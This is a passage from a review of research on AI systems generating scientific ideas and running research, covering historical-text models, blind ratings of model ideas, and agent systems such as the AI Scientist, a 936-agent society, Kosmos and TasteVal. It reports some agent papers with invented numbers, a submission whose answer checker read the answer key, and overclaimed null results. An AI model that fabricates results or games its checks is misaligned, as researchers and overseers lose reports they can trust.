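| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | to 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | to 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions are modern, which is a little unfair to models trained on older text. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930 from their own tests, the gap between talkie and an identical model trained on web pages roughly halved. Most of these models still score close to chance on the harder school questions, so if one of them failed to discover general relativity, we would learn almost nothing about whether language models can make discoveries.

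The most interesting thing any of the historical models has done is write computer programs. Levine and colleagues showed their models a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of the problems, but all the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that talkie, whose training text predates the first digital computers, has some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Larger models solved slightly more problems.

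The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter, which Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. *Machina Mirabilis*, another project with a historical model, has attempted a version of Hassabis's test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions this attempt but still describes the rediscovery of such a theory as a possibility.

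Models trained on old text can also pick up later information. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from the time, and the 13-billion-parameter version had learned details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Archives contain misdated documents, and old books often have modern introductions and footnotes. The TypewriterLM team removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but say they can't be sure they removed everything. A single modern footnote about curved space could spoil the result of a test on general relativity.

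Leakage can return when developers teach the model to hold a conversation, because the usual method relies on example answers from people or modern models, which bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an early version began to write in the style of internet list articles. For TypewriterLM, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues accepted an example answer only if its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the", came from a particular historical document.

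The shortage of text is harder to fix. TypewriterLM had about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to learn from, and talkie had 260 billion. Much of this text is full of errors because software read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text without cleaning it gave only 30% of the performance that text transcribed by people gave with the same amount of computing. They think they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. That would allow a much better test than anyone can run now, but the model would still be far less capable than the agents of 2026. Hassabis's date is also 19 years earlier than talkie's, which leaves less text.

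*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests keeping the answer hidden in another way, by inventing an artificial world with its own physical laws and asking an AI system to work them out. Present-day models could take this test because nobody has written about such a world. If systems succeeded there but still produced no new theories about the real world, the paper argues, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complicated or impossible to test. However, whoever designs the world decides what the system can observe and ensures that there is a simple law to find, a guarantee that scientists don't have.

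## Scientists' ratings of ideas written by models

If researchers score a model's ideas by comparing them with later papers, good ideas that nobody pursued get no credit. Researchers can avoid this by asking scientists to rate the ideas, but the result then depends on how well scientists can judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

### A blind comparison from 2024

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one project proposal each and 79 to review proposals (104 people in all, as some did both). Each writer had ten days and chose one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving a model's mathematics. All the projects were about prompting (finding better ways to instruct an existing model) because such projects need little computing power.

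The competing system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each topic, it looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then ranked proposals in a tournament in which the model repeatedly judged which of two was better.

Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each proposal. All proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell model-written proposals from human-written ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

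On a 10-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. Si and colleagues found this difference statistically significant in all three of their analyses. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were also close, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers'.

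Many people cited the result because earlier comparisons had used only a few reviewers or had let another model do the judging. It was also surprising, since two of the three authors had expected no difference. Yu and colleagues cite both the high novelty scores and the ideas' weaknesses, which were limited variety and doubtful feasibility.

The human competition was not very strong. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is about the middle. The model, meanwhile, could choose from thousands of attempts, but only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were clearly different from one another, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Reviewers complained that the model's proposals were vague about how to do the work, or relied on unsuitable datasets and unrealistic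 assumptions. Nobody had yet tested whether any of the ideas worked.

### When people carried out the ideas

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers do the projects. Each received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, without being told whether a person or the model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers blind. The average scores out of 10 were:

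| | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly further than ratings of the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. The safest reading is that the model's ideas lost their lead and that it is unclear which set was better in the end. People working on the model's ideas spent about 19 fewer hours than those working on the researchers' ideas, though reviewers thought both groups had followed their proposals equally faithfully.

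In the table, the model's ideas lost a full point for novelty even though the method in each proposal had stayed the same. The first reviewers were probably responding in part to how new the proposals sounded.

### Ideas from scientists' own papers

Both of these studies covered one kind of project in one field, using a model that is now more than two years old. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was much larger. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked the authors to rate hypotheses that models had written about the question in their own paper. About 112,000 scientists received an invitation and 6,749 (roughly 6%) took part. Of these, 5,259 gave usable answers, making 25,139 sets of ratings.

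A model read each paper and extracted the authors' hypotheses, the question behind them and some background facts. Bao and colleagues removed cases where the background or question nearly revealed a hypothesis. Then 26 models saw only the background and the question, and each wrote as many hypotheses as the authors had. Each author rated five of these, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, how likely they were to be true and how willing the author would be to pursue them.

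The scientists surveyed did not rate their own hypotheses alongside the models', so the survey can't show whose were better. They also knew that a model had written the hypotheses they rated, unlike the reviewers in 2024.

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. This preference may be partly justified, since authors usually have good reasons for their hypothesis, and a model that reaches a similar one from the same background may have done well. But such ratings favour agreement with the rater, which puts good ideas that the author overlooked at a disadvantage. They would also favour a model that had been trained on the paper. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, a large preprint site, because its papers are common in training data, but they can't rule out that models with secret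 training data had seen the papers they used.

How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true had the strongest link with scientists' willingness to pursue it. When the same person rated two hypotheses, an extra point for likely truth went with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue, compared with about 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Likely truth counted for more in biology and medicine than in social science. Bao and colleagues attribute this difference to the cost of failed experiments.

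Highly cited scientists were less willing than other scientists to pursue the models' hypotheses, although both groups gave the hypotheses similar ratings for novelty, feasibility and likelihood. The survey can't show whether the highly cited scientists were reluctant to use AI or just reluctant to take on somebody else's idea.

Ratings for novelty, feasibility and likely truth were all lowest in the social sciences, though the differences were small. Bao and colleagues checked whether the models' training data might contain too little social science. In a sample of public training text, the wording of social science questions was more common than that of biology or chemistry questions. They suggest instead that ratings were lower because social scientists often have several competing theories about the same thing, so there is no settled view for a model to reproduce. Social scientists may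 also rate more harshly.

The most encouraging result for the models was the variety of hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models that answer straight away tended to produce similar hypotheses to one another, but the reasoning models covered a wider range, which did not differ significantly from that of the human authors. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, and each had only one attempt without feedback.

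### Hypotheses that expect no effect

Scientists sometimes predict that an expected effect will be absent. One of Bao and colleagues' examples concerns how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because hostility towards the other party comes from stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that seeing more opposing views would reduce the hostility. The hypothesis from o3, another OpenAI model, was that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

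People seldom make this kind of bet either. It appeared in 0.8% of the human papers, but nearly all the models made it in fewer than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors made one, none of the models did. Giving models the paper's introduction or access to web search did not close the gap. The gap also appeared in a test on 10,000 journal articles from 2026, which were very unlikely to be in any model's training data.

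A well-supported finding of no effect can save other scientists from years of fruitless work. Journals publish few such findings, so models see few of them in training. Further training to please users might make models even less likely to propose that something has no effect, but the evidence is mixed. Bao and colleagues compared three models with versions trained only to predict text. Two of the further-trained models proposed 71% and 91% fewer hypotheses of no effect, while the third proposed 3% more.

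The prompt may partly explain this. It asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and asking for publishable ideas discourages hypotheses of this kind. The human authors also had preliminary results to guide them, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge, and some may have settled on their hypothesis after seeing the data.

### Papers published since ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues also looked for similar patterns in about 39 million medicine and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025. A program searched each abstract for sentences stating that something had no effect or made no difference. The share of abstracts without any such sentence averaged 74% in medicine and 77% in social science. This share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but then rose sharply, especially in medicine.

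They also used embeddings to map the papers by subject. After 2022, the centre of each field moved away from its 2010 position faster. In medicine, the papers spread out briefly and then drew closer together.

These trends fit the survey, because medicine was also the field that used AI more, and its researchers were the most willing to pursue the models' hypotheses. But the study is observational and compares years without data on which papers' authors used a language model, so anything else that changed around 2022 could have caused the trends. For example, the surge of COVID-19 research was fading at about that time, which could have shifted medicine's centre and narrowed its range.

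Medical studies often take years, so scientists had chosen the hypotheses for most papers published in early 2023 before ChatGPT existed. A model could have affected those papers only at the writing stage. To test this, Bao and colleagues had Claude polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The share of sentences reporting no effect stayed the same.

An abstract also can't show whether the scientists predicted an absence or only found it. Two people who read 100 such sentences agreed that all 100 expressed an absence, but often disagreed about whether it had been predicted. The rise could therefore mean that scientists are proposing fewer hypotheses of this kind, finding fewer such results, or leaving them out of abstracts.

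### Do models' ideas cluster?

Several studies from 2026 compared large sets of ideas instead of rating them one by one. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each time, a model was given five related papers and told to produce something new. The methods ranged from a single request to groups of agents that ranked and revised competing ideas. Most let the model search for other papers available at the time.

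Tang and Yang used embeddings to measure how far apart the ideas were in meaning. Two model ideas in the same area were on average 7.5% closer together than two human papers. The models' ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). The models' ideas covered 28.5% of the topics that became most common in the field the following year, compared with 36.5% for the human papers.

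Some of the second difference comes from the comparison itself. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor point and be about something else, while a model given all five will tend to stay on their subject. Most of the models were also small, but the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did no better, and its ideas were the least varied. The method of generating ideas made more difference. Ideas from a single request stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265, while those from a group of agents that held a discussion reached 0.382, not far below the human papers.

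Models also seem to prefer ideas that connect or combine existing work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and model ideas, including its own, by the reason for doing the research and by the type of method. Connecting separate strands of research was the reason for 12.1% of the human ideas, but for 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing work was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

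One might expect systems that learn from text to combine existing work, and Swanson's fish oil proposal came from the same kind of thinking. The sorting model flagged hardly any of the combinations as superficial, except those from two Qwen models. But the prompt encouraged combining by asking for gaps across a handful of papers. The human authors had their ideas before Chen and colleagues chose the earlier papers. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, which the models' ideas had not been through.

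According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), proposals by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped with earlier papers less than human papers from 2026 did, mainly because people reuse existing methods and research plans far more often. *IdeaTaste* adds that lower overlap does not make the proposals more original than published work. An unused method may have been neglected for good reason, and a familiar method applied to a new problem can produce an important result.

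These findings seem to conflict with Bao and colleagues' result that reasoning models were as varied as human authors. This may be because Bao and colleagues gave the models thousands of specific questions that scientists had already framed, while Tang and Yang let the model choose the question. If so, the lack of variety comes mostly from choosing questions, which Wolf considers the harder part of science.

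### How far to trust the judges

Experts often disagree about ideas. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups placed it on the same side of the ranking. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers at two machine learning conferences, who read finished papers, agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Scores given before the experiments were also poor predictors of scores afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting as proposals tended to do worse as finished projects.

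Models were even less reliable judges. In the 2024 study, the best model agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time. Bao and colleagues asked three newer models to rate the hypotheses in their survey, and none of the correlations with the scientists' ratings was above 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale.

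The model judges also gave higher scores to ideas written by models. Without being shown the scientists' views, DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Research systems often use a model to pick their best ideas, so a developer who relies on those scores will probably overrate the ideas.

Bao and colleagues did better by training a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it correctly picked the hypothesis that a scientist had found more novel in 69% of pairs. They point out that conference reviewers agree only 61.0% of the time, but the comparison is loose because their model saw the scientist's own hypotheses as a guide to that person's taste. A model trained this way also learns the scientists' biases, which may include their preference for familiar ideas.

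Even a perfectly consistent rating of novelty would only be an impression. Bao and colleagues defined novelty as how far a hypothesis went beyond the background given to the model, so a hypothesis that had already appeared in an old paper could still score 9. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper to show that a proposal was not new. But reviewers spent about half an hour on each review, and a proper novelty check can take far longer. Their task also differed from that of experts who searched specifically for copied ideas. A high score from an expert means that someone who knows the subject had probably not come across the idea, which is useful evidence but weaker than a search that finds no earlier version.

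Ratings also can't provide the evidence needed to turn an idea into a discovery. Of all the model ideas in these studies, researchers are reported to have carried out only the 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reviewers gave those an average of 4.13 out of 10 for how well they worked.

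## Research carried out from start to finish by AI agents

Several agent systems propose ideas, test them, and write up the results as a paper. Other scientists can examine such a paper much more thoroughly than a proposal, because it usually comes with code and data that they can use to rerun the tests.

### The AI Scientist

The best-known early system is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024. Jeff Clune, who worked on it, told Scientific American that with this system "the AI gets to be the scientist". It studies only machine learning, where every experiment is a computer program. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe how it works. A user names a subfield, and the system goes through six steps:

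1. Ideas. A language model builds up a list of research directions, each with a plan for experiments. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
2. Code. In the original version, the user supplies a working program and the model edits it. A later version writes its own.
3. Experiments. The original version runs the planned experiments in order. The later one tries many variants of its program, keeps the best and branches out from there.
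4. Analysis. The model receives the results of each experiment, takes notes and draws plots.
5. Paper. The model fills in a conference template section by section and searches for papers to cite.
6. Review. The system writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not decided beforehand to withdraw it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

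That workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. People had also filtered the system's output at each stage before picking the three papers. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering. But it would also have produced others, so the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had already selected. The team's own researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

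Lu and colleagues also report that the system's papers improved with each generation of language models, but the scores came from the system's own reviewer. That reviewer matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other, with 66% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers). However, it would have accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference rejected, whereas human reviewers in a 2021 experiment made that mistake 17% of the time and erred more often by rejecting good papers. Scores from a lenient reviewer can still show that papers are improving, but its approval doesn't mean that a paper is good.

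In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the system's original version. A computer science undergraduate ran it with GPT-4o and asked for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. The user had to supply a working program and two starting ideas, and the system added ten ideas of its own. It labelled all twelve as novel, although one was micro-batching, a standard training technique, and Beel and colleagues knew that the two starting ideas were not entirely new. Its novelty check consisted of keyword searches that returned up to ten papers each.

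Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of those that ran gave meaningless results. One was supposed to compare four settings of a method that estimates a program's accuracy with less computation, but the code used the same setting every time. The code also never reran the standard method for comparison, so the one using less computation appeared to perform better, which is impossible by design. Of the seven papers the system wrote, four contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". Another presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success, although memory use had gone up.

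Each paper the system produced cost about $6 in model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, but still considered the level of automation remarkable. They tested one small dataset in one field, and the system has changed a great deal since.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana's newest version, which deals with several of these faults. Before one agent runs any code, another has to state a hypothesis and the checks it must pass. Several such pairs work in parallel and share what they learn. A separate agent compares the numbers in the finished paper with the stored results. In one project, the system produced a search algorithm for tuning large sets of numbers. The algorithm matched or beat a standard one on five of seven simulated control tasks it had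 not been trained on.

Lange and colleagues are more cautious about ideas, writing that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue small improvements to whatever already works. For their one paper at a 2026 conference, researchers worked alongside a development version of the system and made limited edits, so the paper is evidence for the model as a collaborator rather than as a virtual scientist.

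### A society of 936 agents

The largest test so far is *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies. They posted these to a shared server, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

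Most of the studies were about small open language models with at most 14 billion parameters. This subject is narrow, and it suits agents well because they could check every result by running code.

The agents were good at finding errors in numbers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported that the main hypothesis held up, which is unusually low for a scientific literature. When agents recalculated headline results from the saved data, they reproduced every claim they tested.

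One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees. When the money for model calls ran out, the referees stopped, so the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

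Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections mentioned the limitation. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data. About half of the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion, but so did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

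The agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, which doesn't follow because a small study can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as if they showed a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself.

### How the agents' papers compared with human papers

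Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and scored them on a 10-point scale. Maier gives the average differences:

| Quality | Who scored higher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Careful matching of claims to evidence | Agents | 2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | Agents | 2.01 |
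| Detail needed to reproduce the work | Agents | 1.27 |
| Novelty | Humans | 0.39 |
| Significance | Humans | 0.30 |

The agents' overall lead over humans came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so Times Higher Education's report that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans is too broad. The procedure may have mattered more than the models.

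The judges' scores also call for caution because the judges read only the text, as the journal's weaker referees had. Their high marks for careful claims are hard to reconcile with the journal's finding that about three-quarters of its submissions overclaimed. Bao and colleagues found that model judges tend to overrate ideas written by models, which would favour the agents here.

Another bias might favour the humans. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles. ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles whose abstracts explicitly claimed novelty, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the difference was larger for originality than for significance and rigour. This may be because more original work makes such claims more often. But if human authors advertise novelty more than the agents did, the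 judges could have overrated the novelty of the human work. A gap of 0.39 points is small enough for either bias to matter.

A second comparison looked at what the papers contained instead of asking for a score. It covered the agents' most popular topic, continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without it forgetting what it already knows. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

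Some of this gap comes from selection. Conferences favour new methods and reject most submissions, while nobody had filtered the agent studies in this way. If a conference had accepted 32% of the 125 agent studies, the rate at ICLR in 2025, and had chosen purely for novelty, its 40 accepted papers would have included all 25 studies that introduced something new. That is 63%, still well short of 90%. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

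The way the society worked may also have discouraged new methods. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, which encourages honesty but gives an agent little reason to keep working until it finds a solution. According to Maier, agents in controlled trials explored less when they could see the others' scores, and converged on whichever approach was ahead early on.

### Analysing data that scientists supply

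A scientist gives Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific and its collaborators, a real scientific dataset and a broad aim. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours, in which some agents analyse the data while others search the literature. All of them add their findings to a shared record, which the system uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers, and every statement in the final reports links to the code or paper behind it.

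Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by repeating the analysis themselves or searching the literature. Overall, 79.4% were accurate, but the rate depended on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Share that was accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combined the two | 57.9% |

Judging by the percentages, only 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate, so the accuracy figure for interpretations is very rough. It also matters most for discovery, because scientists usually want to publish an interpretation, such as "this is why these cells die", rather than a result, such as "this gene becomes less active with age". Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

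Kosmos's developers highlight seven discoveries, three of which reproduced findings from unpublished or preprinted work that Kosmos had not read during the run. In one, Kosmos received measurements from an unpublished study of mice whose brains had been cooled to protect them from injury. It concluded, as the original researchers had, that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and of the molecules that carry energy in cells. Of the 15 substances that Kosmos ranked highest, nine matched the researchers' list. Kosmos was not recalling the result, because the study was unpublished at the time, but people had designed the experiment and already knew that cooling protected the brain.

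The other four discoveries were new, according to Mitchener and colleagues. The most ambitious concerned neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Kosmos found that genes for enzymes called flippases became less active there with age. Flippases keep a certain fatty molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. When the molecule reaches the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that the decline in flippases makes the neurons vulnerable. The researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend in human brains. This gene activity evidence makes the explanation more plausible, but nobody tested whether immune cells remove these neurons.

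Collaborating scientists estimated that one run did work equivalent to about six months of their own. But checking the output also takes time. A typical report contains three or four findings, each supported by about 25 claims, and at the overall accuracy rate about five of those claims would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automatic method can reliably identify the claims that are accurate, new and important. Separate runs on the same data may also reach different findings.

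Agents have also collected new data. In *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026), a system designed an online psychology experiment, ran it on 288 people and wrote three papers from the data. Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, plus about $4,500 to pay the participants. The researchers chose the field and supplied three established tests, of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. All three papers reported little or no relationship between the abilities they compared. These results may be useful, but the first paper attributed its result to the known problem that tests with a reliable average effect often measure differences between individuals poorly, which would leave open whether the two abilities are related.

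### Letting an agent choose the question

In all these projects, people chose the topic, and in some they also chose the data. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) left more of the choice to the agent. The instructions suggested only that it look at social problems it could study with open data. The agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote at least 15 possible questions, got criticism of the best five from another model, chose one, and did the study on a laptop. A Claude agent reran the work and reviewed the draft. Fujimura reported all five runs rather than only the best papers.

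All five runs produced a finished paper without human advice. Their questions were specific and sensible, such as whether new satellite data could help match wetlands that flood in similar ways. But four of the five studies relied on the same kind of satellite data, though no run could see another. The instructions required a recent technology with public data and a public answer to check against, and few resources fit that description.

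People also influenced the work more than it first seems. The agent received about 7,300 words of instructions and a 2,400-word procedure for finding a question. In earlier trial runs, when its field was set to computer science, it chose topics such as computer memory caches. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the agent's next 15 candidate questions were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled test, but a person's choice of a sentence or two seems to have determined much of what the agent studied.

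As in the society of 936 agents, the calculations were sound but the interpretations were less reliable. The reviewing agent reproduced the numbers in every first draft. The draft of the wetland study reported that the satellite data improved the matching, but its abstract left out that replacing this data with shuffled data had changed the results just as much. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that it had not established any improvement.

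Two other models then scored the final papers. They gave good marks for correctness and low ones for novelty, averaging 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. No human had yet rated the papers, and the sample was small. Fujimura concludes that autonomous agents most need to get better at finding important questions.

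Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents scopes ranging from a narrow topic to a whole field, and told them to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not to stop. The agents produced results in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area, they proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has run. Gusev and Bernal Neira think agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in the areas they tried. This is compatible with Fujimura's low novelty scores, since most routine research does not open up new questions.

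### Choosing experiments for a set problem

The best result for agents comes from a test that gives them the research question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from them, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data for a language model. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out. The model then read a report on the results, with a score for any solution it had submitted, and decided what to try next. The model had up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip.

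Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, using the same coding agent and no AI help with their decisions. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt. They compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between the eight problems. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

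This looks hard to reconcile with the society of agents, whose studies rarely offered a better method. One likely reason for the difference is that a model in TasteVal could have its solutions scored, usually in under ten minutes each, so it could tell whether it was getting closer. The agents in the society usually had to decide for themselves what counted as success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of scoring by hiding the scoring method on four problems. The efficiency of two Claude models fell by about half, though with only four problems this could be chance. The experts had worked with the score visible, so comparing them with the models in that test was unfair to the models.

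The tests also used different human opponents. The experts in TasteVal had 40 hours of computing to work on an assigned problem, while the continual-learning papers were written by researchers who chose their own problems, and had been accepted at major conferences. A person can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

The studies agree more about invention than their headline figures suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the models' solutions by how they related to published methods. Most either tuned a standard method or combined several, a few changed one, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, as 72% of their solutions combined existing methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified one. TasteVal therefore can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing methods, because its problems gave neither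 much reason to invent any.

TasteVal also found the same weakness in judging evidence as the other studies. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. A model can still do well this way when the score is reliable and it has many attempts, but in a study with a single small dataset, the same habit would produce false findings.

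Choosing which projects are worth doing is a separate skill, and there is less evidence about it. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written with Claude, and had experienced researchers choose the better proposal in each pair. Other researchers agreed with those choices about 77% of the time. *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* reports that models did worse. A reader objected that the researchers had discussed their choices while the models could not, and the reply confirmed that human agreement had beaten chance only after the discussion. If experts need to talk to agree on which project is better, their judgement is a weak standard for testing models. A better test would fund some projects picked by models and some picked by people, then compare the results some years later.

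## Model-generated hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Kosmos's explanation for why neurons are vulnerable in Alzheimer's disease was not tested on living cells. Hypotheses from two other systems have been, and *Nature* published papers on both projects in May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist proposed treatments for leukaemia and liver scarring. Robin, from FutureHouse, which also made PaperQA2, proposed one for a common cause of blindness. In both projects, language models wrote the hypotheses, and people made the final choice of what to test and did the laboratory work.

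### How Co-Scientist works

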